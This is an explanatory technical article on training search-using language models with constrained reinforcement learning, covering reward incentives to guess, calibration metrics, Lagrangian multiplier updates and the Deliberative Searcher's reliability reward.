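# Constrained reinforcement learning for reliable search-augmented language models

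## Why do search-using language models trained only for correct answers give confident wrong ones?

A search-augmented language model can issue search queries and read the results before it answers. Commercial assistants with web search are familiar examples, and academic groups build smaller ones from an open model and a stored copy of Wikipedia. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For factual questions, the simplest reward is one point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise.

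Training a search-using language model only for correct answers increases the number it gets right, but does little to make the remaining wrong answers look different from the right ones. People who ask a question because they don't know the answer will have trouble telling them apart. Constrained reinforcement learning is one proposed remedy. The developer keeps correctness as the goal but adds a constraint, which is a requirement with a stated threshold that training must also meet, such as reliability of at least 0.9 or a cap on the number of searches.

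### One question through the search loop

The standard example of such training is *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained open Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search while they reason. Suppose someone asks one of these models where the director of the film *Memories of Murder* was born.

The prompt instructs the model to reason first, then write either a search query between one pair of markers or its answer between another pair. The model reasons that it needs the director's name and writes a query for it. Software around the model detects the closing marker, pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine and inserts the three best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into the text. Everything the model writes next depends on these passages as well as on the question. One passage names Bong Joon-ho, so the model writes a second query,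 about his birthplace, and the process repeats. It stops when the model gives an answer or reaches a fixed limit on actions. The complete attempt, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer, is called a rollout.

Suppose the second search returns passages about Bong's films and his studies at Yonsei University in Seoul, but none that gives his birthplace. The model could search again, or it could answer "Seoul", which is plausible but wrong (he comes from Daegu). It could also abstain, meaning decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The Search-R1 prompt allows any number of searches and tells the model to answer directly once it needs no further knowledge, but it doesn't give the model the option to abstain.

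### Training on correctness alone

Search-R1 gives a reward of 1 if the text between the answer markers exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues deliberately left out more elaborate rewards, such as points for format or quality scores from a second neural network. The model earns nothing for its reasoning or queries unless they lead to the reference answer, "Daegu".

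An algorithm has to turn these rewards into changes in the model. One that Jin and colleagues tested is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each next step, and samples a group of rollouts for the same question. Each rollout i then gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than its group:

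Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the birthplace question. Two search a third time, find the right passage and answer "Daegu". Five answer "Seoul" and one says "I don't know". The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two correct rollouts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get −0.58 each. Training raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for those in the other six, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages large departures from the starting model.

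A rollout also contains retrieved passages, which the model did not write. If the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) included them, the model would learn to reproduce whichever Wikipedia paragraphs appeared in successful attempts, which has nothing to do with searching or reasoning well. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, so that only tokens the model generated count towards the loss. The passages still influence what the model writes next. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, masking raised average exact match over seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431.

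Those two figures come from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the default algorithm in Search-R1, which judges a rollout using a separately trained network instead of a group average. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs, and which of the two gave the better final score depended on the starting model. The approach does produce more right answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.431, compared with 0.304 when it was given search results along with the question and 0.276 after the same style of reinforcement learning without a search engine. Even so, more than half of its answers don't match the reference. Exact match is strict, so some of those will be right answers in different words. It also doesn't measure how confidently the model stated the rest.

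### The incentive to guess

In the group of eight, "Seoul" and "I don't know" received the same advantage because both earned the lower of the two possible rewards. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, while abstaining has an expected reward of 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even at one chance in a hundred.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a correct response scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof does not depend on where the model's information comes from, so it also applies to models that search. Search reduces the number of questions on which the model has to guess, but when it turns up nothing useful, the model still has the same incentive to guess.

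GRPO carries this incentive into training in two ways. First, over thousands of questions, attempts that commit to an answer sometimes get a positive advantage and attempts that abstain never do, so the model becomes more likely to answer in general, even when it has little to go on. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as an answer the model found in a passage. Second, if all eight rollouts give the wrong answer "Seoul", every reward is 0 and equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0. Training on that question then does nothing to discourage the confident error, even though such questions are where the model most needs discouraging.

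If wrong answers lose points, guessing is no longer always better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t, give 1 point for a correct answer, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one and give 0 for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at a target of 0.9. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0. Rewards for abstention and constraints on reliability both move training away from that case.

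Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, rather than to the correctness reward. They argue that pretraining would produce errors even if the text contained none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could suppress such errors, but right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward a model for admitting uncertainty instead of guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, which developers use to compare finished models, also grade answers strictly right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

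A proof that a strategy is best under a scoring rule doesn't show that a particular training run will find it, but the behavioural evidence mostly agrees with the proof. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the open model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong, but it abstained on 55.2% of one question set after training with a reward that gave abstention full credit. Song and colleagues (2025), cited in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), warned that reinforcement fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. However, *HalluHard* also reports that GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often on short factual questions with its reasoning mode on than with it off, so longer reasoning does not in itself make a model guess more.

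### Calibration and the four outcomes

Accuracy alone can't describe this problem because it ignores the model's expressed confidence. If a model attaches a confidence to every answer, as a number or in words, and a cut-off divides the answers into certain and uncertain, each answer has one of four outcomes. The invented counts below show these outcomes for a model that answers 100 questions.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
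|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong | 30 | 15 |

Accuracy here is 55%. The false-certain rate is 30%, meaning that 30% of all answers are wrong but given with high confidence. Coverage is 75%, meaning that the model answers 75% of questions with high confidence. The paper on the Deliberative Searcher, a search model trained under a constraint, defines reliability as the share of answers that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. Reliability here is 60%.

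A correctness reward gives this model 55 points. If the model stated all 15 of its uncertain wrong answers with full confidence, it would still get 55 points, but its false-certain rate would rise from 30% to 45% and its reliability would fall to 45%. The reward depends only on whether answers are correct (the table's rows), not on how certain the model says it is (the columns). The table excludes abstentions because they offer no answer to be right or wrong, whereas an uncertain answer still gives the user something to follow up.

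Calibration is the finer-grained version of the same idea. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

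ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If a model gives 80 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives 20 answers at 40% confidence and gets 40% right, its expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24. A low value is less of an achievement than it sounds. A model that is right 40% of the time and attaches "40% confident" to everything has an error of zero, yet its confidence gives no help in picking out the right answers.

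### How large the problem is in current systems

Search has nearly eliminated hallucination on easy questions with short answers. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of which about 3% are themselves faulty. They built a harder test, HalluHard, with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then picks out individual claims, retrieves the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs, and counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support it. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and grades the whole response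 rather than individual claims.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered it by less than a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate was slightly higher with search for Claude on coding and for GPT on law, but sampling could explain differences this small. On research questions, search cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT. The rate of claims that the cited source did not support also fell, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT, but these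 claims remained far more common than faulty references. Readers may miss this kind of error because the link works and the paper is real.

These rates are not false-certain rates, because HalluHard counts a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination, and Fan and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were. The judge is also imperfect. In a check on about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of content judgements, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The benchmark also cannot show that a correctness-only reward caused the errors, since it compares finished commercial models without varying their training.

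A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on the incentive to guess. Fan and colleagues gave several models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and to give false answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure paper, so a guess has a small chance of being right, which is enough to make guessing score better on average than abstaining when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

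HalluHard's published results stop at models from late 2025. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks newer models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses but does not test search. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and either got the remaining third or so of the questions wrong or declined to answer them. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate.

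## What does a constraint do that an extra reward term does not?

A developer who wants fewer confident errors can deduct points for them. Training then maximises the share of correct answers minus λ times the false-certain rate, where λ is the size of the deduction. Kalai and colleagues' penalty of t/(1 − t) is one way to choose λ. But developers can more easily specify the result they want, such as at most 15% of answers being wrong and confident, and no general formula converts that limit into a value of λ. The right value depends on how well the model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, which changes during training. With a constraint, the developer sets the 15% limit and the training algorithm finds λ.

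### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. For a search model, the state is all the text so far, including retrieved passages, and the action is what the model writes next. The search engine is part of the rule that produces the next state.

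A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. In the form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, the problem with one cost is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. A policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ d. A minimum requirement can also be written as an upper limit. For example, "reliability of at least 0.9" means "unreliability of at most 0.1".

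The cost can be any number, but *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a cost of 1 when a rollout breaks the rule and 0 when it doesn't. The average cost is the rate of violations, so a developer can read the limit as a percentage. If a search model gets a cost of 1 for each confident wrong answer, C(π) is the false-certain rate, and the limit in the opening example is d = 0.15.

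### How training finds the weight

The usual method moves the constraint into the objective, with an adjustable weight called a multiplier. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training looks for the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen to minimize it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows, which rules the policy out. If a policy keeps within the limit, the minimum of L is R(π), reached when the penalty term is zero. The solution is therefore the feasible policy with the highest reward.

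In practice, training alternates between two updates. The policy update holds λ fixed and improves the model's parameters θ on the combined reward:

θ ← θ + α · ∇[R(θ) − λ · C(θ)]

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc, so PPO or GRPO can do it. The multiplier update then compares the measured cost with the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C(θ) − d))

The step sizes α and η scale each update. With η = 0.1 and a limit of 0.15, a false-certain rate of 0.40 raises λ by 0.025, and a rate of 0.10 lowers it by 0.005. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the policy nearly settles for the current λ before λ changes much. The Deliberative Searcher multiplies λ by a factor instead of adding to it, but λ changes in the same direction.

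Experiments on simulated robots show why developers might want to avoid choosing λ by hand. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, it ran up massive costs. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe and never learned to earn any reward. Tessler and colleagues limited the average torque in six simulated robots to 25%, and compared fixed weights with an adaptive multiplier. Three of the robots show the range of outcomes:

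| Average torque / reward | Swimmer | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.4% / 94.4 | 24.6% / 3,364.1 | 37.8% / 2,989.5 |
| Fixed λ = 0.1 | 32.8% / 16.5 | 13.6% / 823.5 | 13.9% / −0.4 |
| Fixed λ = 100 | 2.4% / 11.7 | 17.8% / 266.1 | 13.9% / −2.4 |
| Adaptive λ | 24.0% / 72.7 | 25.2% / 591.6 | 26.7% / 1,547.1 |

A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 was too weak for the Swimmer but strong enough to stop the HalfCheetah from earning any reward. The adaptive multiplier did much better on both, although it left the HalfCheetah slightly over the limit. It did badly on Walker2d, where training with no penalty finished within the limit and earned more than five times the reward. The results also look noisy, since the Swimmer used more torque with a small penalty than with none. They are better evidence that one fixed weight doesn't suit every task than that an adaptive weight always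 finds the best policy.

Tessler and colleagues give another reason to adjust λ during training. Rewards are low early on and rise later, so a penalty that suits the finished policy may outweigh the reward at the start, and the policy may learn to avoid the penalty by doing very little.

### Three policies and a limit of 15%

An invented example shows which policies a fixed λ can and can't select. Suppose a search model has only three possible policies. If it always answers, 60% of its responses are correct and 40% are wrong and confident. If it answers selectively, 50% are correct, 10% are wrong and confident, and 40% are abstentions. The third policy is to never answer. Each policy's score is its share of correct responses minus λ times its share of wrong and confident ones.

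| Policy | Correct | False-certain | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −1.80 |
| Answer selectively | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always answering scores highest when λ is below 1/3, answering selectively when λ is between 1/3 and 5, and never answering when λ is above 5. Each threshold depends on the accuracy of the answers that the more talkative policy adds. Always answering adds 40 answers per hundred questions to the selective policy's 60. Of those 40, 10 are right and 30 are wrong, an accuracy of 25%, and λ = 1/3 is the penalty that corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' confidence target of 25%. The selective policy gets 50 of its 60 answers right, or 83%, and λ = 5 corresponds to a target of 83%.

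Under the limit of 0.15 on the false-certain rate, always answering is ruled out because its rate is 0.40, while answering selectively is allowed because its rate is 0.10. The best policy mixes the two until the rate reaches the limit. If the model always answers with probability p and answers selectively otherwise, its false-certain rate is 0.10 + 0.30p. This reaches 0.15 at p = 1/6, where the correct share is 0.50 + 0.10/6, or about 0.517.

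No fixed λ makes this mixture the single best policy. Below 1/3 the model always answers, and just above 1/3 it answers selectively. At exactly 1/3, both policies and every mixture of them earn the same reward, 0.467, so the reward does not favor the one-in-six mixture over any other. A developer who tunes λ by hand will see only false-certain rates of 40% or 10%, or a model that never answers.

### Why the multiplier can oscillate

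The alternating updates reach the right mixture only as an average over time. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the model switches at once to whichever policy scores highest. At first the model always answers, so its false-certain rate is 0.40 and λ rises by 0.025 per update. After 14 updates λ is 0.35, which is above 1/3, and the model switches to answering selectively. Its false-certain rate falls to 0.10, so λ falls by 0.005 per update until it is below 1/3 and the model switches back. From then on, each update with the always-answer policy is followed by five with the selective policy, which together cancel the rise in λ. Averaged over this cycle, the false-certain rate is exactly 0.15 and the correct share is 0.517. But a developer who stops training and releases the latest model gets a false-certain rate of either 0.40 or 0.10.

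Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a task where an agent moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much of the rest as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the task perfectly, but the agent can't learn to do so from any fixed weighting of the rewards. With alternating updates, the multipliers rose and fell in turn, and the agent switched between policies that were each wrong. It also switched late. In one run, a multiplier crossed the switching point at around update 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until around 390,000 because it had to relearn the other behaviour. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

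One remedy is to average all the policies from training, but averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't average their behaviour, and storing every version is impractical. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy the current multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier while the agent is in use. For a search model, this would require someone to keep checking its answers for correctness after release. Tessler and colleagues shrink the multiplier's step size as training goes on. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update meant to make the last policy converge, not only the average.

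The three-policy example exaggerates the problem for language models. A real model can answer at many levels of caution, so a small change in λ may produce a small change in behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that when only one policy is best at the final λ, the alternating updates approach it and the oscillation does no lasting harm. It is still sensible for a developer to measure the false-certain rate of the released version, since the average over training is a poor guide to it.

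### What strong duality promises

Training solves the problem in a different order from the one that defines it. The definition picks a policy first and then the worst λ for that policy. The alternating updates find the best policy for each λ and then look for the λ that gives the lowest value. In general, the second order gives only an upper limit on what a feasible policy can achieve, and the difference between the two is called the duality gap. Strong duality means that the gap is zero:

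max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ) = min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ)

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this under two main assumptions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must satisfy every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). In the example, the selective policy meets that condition when the limit is 0.15, but no policy can meet it when the limit is zero, because a false-certain rate can't be negative.

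The proof relies on mixing policies. For any two policies, there is a third whose expected reward and costs are the weighted average of theirs, so the achievable combinations of reward and costs form a convex set, with no gaps or dents that a penalty would miss. In the example with three policies, adding λd back to the best score gives an upper limit on reward of 0.60 at λ = 0 and 0.55 at λ = 1. The limit reaches its lowest value, 0.517, at λ = 1/3, and the best mixture gets the same reward. Without mixtures, the best feasible policy would get only 0.50, leaving a gap of 0.017.

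A neural network can't represent every possible policy, so Paternain and colleagues extend the result to networks that come within an error ε of any policy. The gap is then no longer zero, but it is at most proportional to ε. This limit also grows with the size of the multiplier, so a demanding constraint requires a closer approximation to keep the gap small. They tested this on a small grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, avoiding the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when an exact method found the best policy for each λ. It shrank more slowly when single training steps replaced the exact method, and it grew when the agent could distinguish fewer positions on the grid.

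Strong duality does not guarantee that training a language model will find the best policy. The convergence result assumes that each round of reinforcement learning gets close to the best possible score for the current λ, which is hard to verify for a model with billions of parameters. A zero duality gap also doesn't guarantee that the last policy is a good one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues showed that even knowing the ideal λ may not be enough to recover the best policy.

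The theorem also assumes that the environment behaves the same way throughout. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a policy must meet its constraint under a range of possible environments. The gap in that example is nonzero, but it disappears when the range shrinks to a single environment. A developer who wanted one model to stay under 15% with any search engine would face this harder problem.

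Under strong duality, as Paternain and colleagues point out, varying a constraint's limit and varying a penalty's weight give the same set of best trade-offs. So a constraint can't make a model more accurate at a given false-certain rate than the best penalty could. But it lets the developer choose a trade-off by setting a limit on the false-certain rate directly, and it can hold the model at a trade-off that falls between the ones a fixed penalty selects.

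### When no policy can meet the threshold

A model can always meet a limit on confident errors alone by refusing to answer, but a minimum rate of correct answers may be impossible to meet. Suppose the developer in the example also required at least 55% of answers to be correct. The highest rate achievable under the 15% limit is 51.7%, so no policy satisfies both requirements.

The multiplier update cannot detect this. Some constraint stays violated at every update, so its multiplier keeps rising. If the violation never falls below 0.05, a step size of 0.1 adds at least 0.005 to the multiplier per update, or at least 50 over 10,000 updates. In Paternain and colleagues' analysis, the multiplier is infinite. The penalty eventually outweighs the original reward, and training mostly just reduces the violation.

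Tessler and colleagues allow a maximum λ. If training reaches it, the constraint becomes an ordinary fixed penalty and the model may not meet the threshold. Achiam and colleagues use a recovery step that ignores the reward and only reduces the constraint violation until the policy is feasible again. This helps after a bad update but not when the threshold is out of reach. Girgis and colleagues rescale the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to add up to 1, which keeps the weights bounded but still lets one constraint dominate. In each case, a λ that keeps climbing is a sign that the developer should relax the threshold or find a better model.

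### Averages, hard rules and single answers

All the constraints so far apply to an average. A false-certain rate of 15% could mean 5% on three quarters of the questions and 45% on the rest, which might be the medical ones. The constraint would still be met, and nothing would push training to even out the difference unless the developer set a separate limit for medical questions.

Averaging hides more when the cost is a score, because low scores can offset high ones. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) wanted every chatbot response to have a harm score of zero or below. They judged this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average score instead, with an adjustable margin to control how often harmful responses occur. But if four responses score −2 and one scores +5, the average is −0.6, which meets a limit of zero even though one response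 in five is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps the stricter definition, in which a response is safe only if its own score is zero or below. The yes-or-no costs used by Girgis and colleagues also prevent offsetting, but their constraint still limits a rate rather than each response.

A hard rule applies to each rollout. In the Deliberative Searcher, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) set the whole reward to zero if the output breaks the required format, and call this a hard constraint. The rule has no threshold or multiplier, and the trained model can still break the format. Such a rule works well for formatting, which a model can nearly always get right. It would not work for confident errors, because a correctness reward already gives them zero.

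Neither approach guarantees any single answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee, with a stated probability, that the finished model meets even its average constraint, and proposes a method that aims to. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their mean. These methods place stronger requirements on the model as a whole, but a user still can't infer from them that a particular answer is correct. The same is true of conformal methods, which use held-out questions to control an error rate.

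### From robots to language models

Altman's book gave the field its standard framework. Linear programming gives exact solutions to constrained problems with few states and known rules, but neural networks needed other methods. Constrained Policy Optimization, in 2017, recalculated its multipliers at every update to keep the policy close to satisfying its constraints throughout training. Achiam and colleagues compared it with a multiplier that changed more slowly, which often corrected too much or too little. When the four-legged robot learned to run at around iteration 350, its costs rose faster than the slower multiplier could follow. This delay matters for a physical robot, which can do damage while it learns. A language model's wrong answers during training harm nobody, so later work on language models mostly uses the simpler alternating updates of Reward Constrained Policy Optimization.

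In 2023, two groups brought constraints to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on scores that imitate people's preferences. Moskovitz and colleagues wanted to stop training from pushing those scores so high that they no longer reflected quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes their method as first finding the score beyond which a more trusted measure stops improving, then using multipliers to hold the model at that score. Dai and colleagues collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a model to predict each, and maximised helpfulness under a limit on harm. After three rounds, human evaluators rated their 7-billion-parameter model as both more helpful and less harmful than before.

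*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a return to a fixed penalty, which removes the multiplier's oscillations but requires a suitable weight from the start. Yin and colleagues kept the adjustable multiplier, citing Paternain and colleagues for strong duality and adapting the updates of Tessler and Dai to a model that searches.

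## How does the Deliberative Searcher train a search model under a reliability constraint?

Yin and colleagues train the Deliberative Searcher, a model that searches, by alternately updating the policy and the multiplier. They train it to maximize correct answers while keeping reliability at 0.9 or more. The model gives each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, so a user who sees "Seoul" with a score of 2 knows to check it.

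Yin and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in July 2025 and withdrew it the next day, explaining that inconsistent base models had made its comparisons unfair. A revised version appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a family of models trained for both safety and ability, and the last of their several training stages uses the same method.

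### Searching, reading and scoring

The training prompt lets the model reason, search, read a document, state its confidence or answer. Software around the model carries out the searches and reads, much as in Search-R1, but retrieval has two stages. A search returns only a numbered list of documents, each with its title and the first 50 characters of its text. To see more, the model must write a read command with a document's number, and the software inserts the full text.

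With only fifty characters of text, the entry for a biography might stop at "Bong Joon-ho is a South Korean film director, prod", so the model has to choose mostly by title. Yin and colleagues argue that this gives reinforcement learning more to learn from, because choosing a document becomes an explicit decision. Rollouts that open the right document will tend to score higher than those that open the wrong one, so training can reinforce the right choice.

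The prompt requires the model to give a confidence score after each search or read, before the next one. The model adds a final score at the end of its answer. The question in the paper's worked example is how many more blocks BERT base has than the model in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer.

| Action | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the layers of BERT base | 12 layers | 4 |
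| Search for the original Transformer's architecture | Ambiguous results | 2 |
| Read document 5 | A stack of six identical layers | 8 |
| Read document 0 | Both architectures confirmed | 9 |

The model answers "6 more layers" with a final score of 9, and the paper marks this correct. The model opened another document after finding the number it needed, which Yin and colleagues interpret as a habit of verification. They attribute the habit to the training objective, but a single example with no untrained model for comparison can't show where it came from. The answer also depends on how one reads the question. The original Transformer has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, so counting both gives 12 and a difference of zero. Comparing only encoders is reasonable because BERT has no decoder, but the model's score of 9 doesn't reflect the ambiguity.

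Only the final confidence score affects the reward. Yin and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that the intermediate scores mainly serve to build the user's trust. Training can still change the intermediate scores, because GRPO adjusts the probability of everything the model writes in a rollout, but the reward doesn't depend on whether those scores were justified when the model gave them. A developer who wanted the model to stop searching once its confidence reached 8 would first have to test how reliable an intermediate score of 8 is.

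### The reward

A cut-off of 5 on the final score separates certain answers from uncertain ones. Yin and colleagues call this cut-off the "reliability threshold" in their list of settings and use the same name elsewhere for the target of 0.9, but the two numbers do different jobs. If the output follows the required format, its reward is:

r = r_acc + λ · r_rel

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. The reliability term r_rel is 1 if the answer is either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, and 0 otherwise. Output that breaks the format gets a total reward of 0, which is less than a well-formed wrong answer gets.

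The model's reliability, U, is the average of r_rel over many rollouts, so the formula is the usual combined reward. It has a plus sign because the constraint sets a minimum.

| Outcome | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, certain | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Correct, uncertain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, uncertain | 0.11 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Wrong, certain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
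| Malformed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1, correctness still matters most, because the lowest reward for a correct answer is five times the highest reward for a wrong one. But the reward also distinguishes between wrong answers. If every rollout in a group gives the wrong answer "Seoul", those with a low confidence score earn 0.2 and those with a high one earn 0.1. GRPO can therefore discourage confident errors even on a question that the model never gets right.

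The reward encourages the model to label its guesses as uncertain, but it doesn't discourage guessing. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, then saying it with low confidence earns 0.2 when λ is 0.1. A guess with the same low confidence earns 0.2 + 0.8p on average, where p is its chance of being right, so guessing never earns less on average.

### When "certain" earns more than "uncertain"

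The formula also determines how sure the model should be before it marks an answer as certain. What follows is a deduction from the reward, not an experimental finding. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is:

certain: 0.1 + 0.9p + λp

uncertain: 0.1 + 0.9p + λ(1 − p)

The difference is λ(2p − 1), which is positive exactly when p is greater than one half. Raising λ makes the correct label worth more but does not move this cut-off, so at any positive λ the model does best to mark an answer as certain when it is more likely right than wrong.

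A cut-off of one half is a low bar for the word "certain", and the target of 0.9 doesn't raise it. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. It gets the most reward by marking every answer certain, and its false-certain rate is then 40%. The label corresponds to what Kalai and colleagues call a confidence target of 0.5, so a user who reads "certain" as "at least 90% likely" would be badly misled. The cut-off is one half because the formula gives equal credit for a certain correct answer and an uncertain wrong one, and unequal credit would move it.

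The same calculation limits how reliable a model can be while it tries to answer correctly. On a question it has probability p of answering correctly, the better label is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If a model has a 90% chance on half of its questions and a 40% chance on the rest, its reliability can't exceed the average of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.75. To do better, it has to separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply, and reading more can help. One more document might move the chance of being right from 60% to either 95% or 10%, and either change makes the label easier to choose. A larger λ increases the reward for this extra reading.

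The reward also ignores differences within each category. A correct answer gets the same reward with a score of 7 as with a 10, so training gives the model no direct reason to make its 7s right 70% of the time. Yin and colleagues also describe a continuous variant, in which the reliability reward depends on the score itself. Its effect would depend on the exact formula. Let c be the score divided by 10, let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability that the answer is correct. A reward of 1 − |y − c| is highest on average at c = 1 when p is above one half and at c = 0 when p is below it, so it pushes scores to the two extremes. A reward of 1 − (y − c)² is highest on average at c = p, so it favours scores that match the probability of being correct.

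### How the multiplier moves

After each policy update, training measures reliability U and changes the multiplier:

λ ← λ · exp(0.1 · (0.9 − U))

The multiplier λ starts at 0.01, the step size is 0.1 and the reliability target is 0.9. If reliability stays at 0.65, each update multiplies λ by exp(0.025), an increase of about 2.5%. At that rate λ grows tenfold every ln(10)/0.025, or about 92, updates, so it reaches 1.0 after about 184. A reliability of 0.65 is realistic, since the finished 7-billion-parameter model had a reliability of 0.66 on test questions like those used in training.

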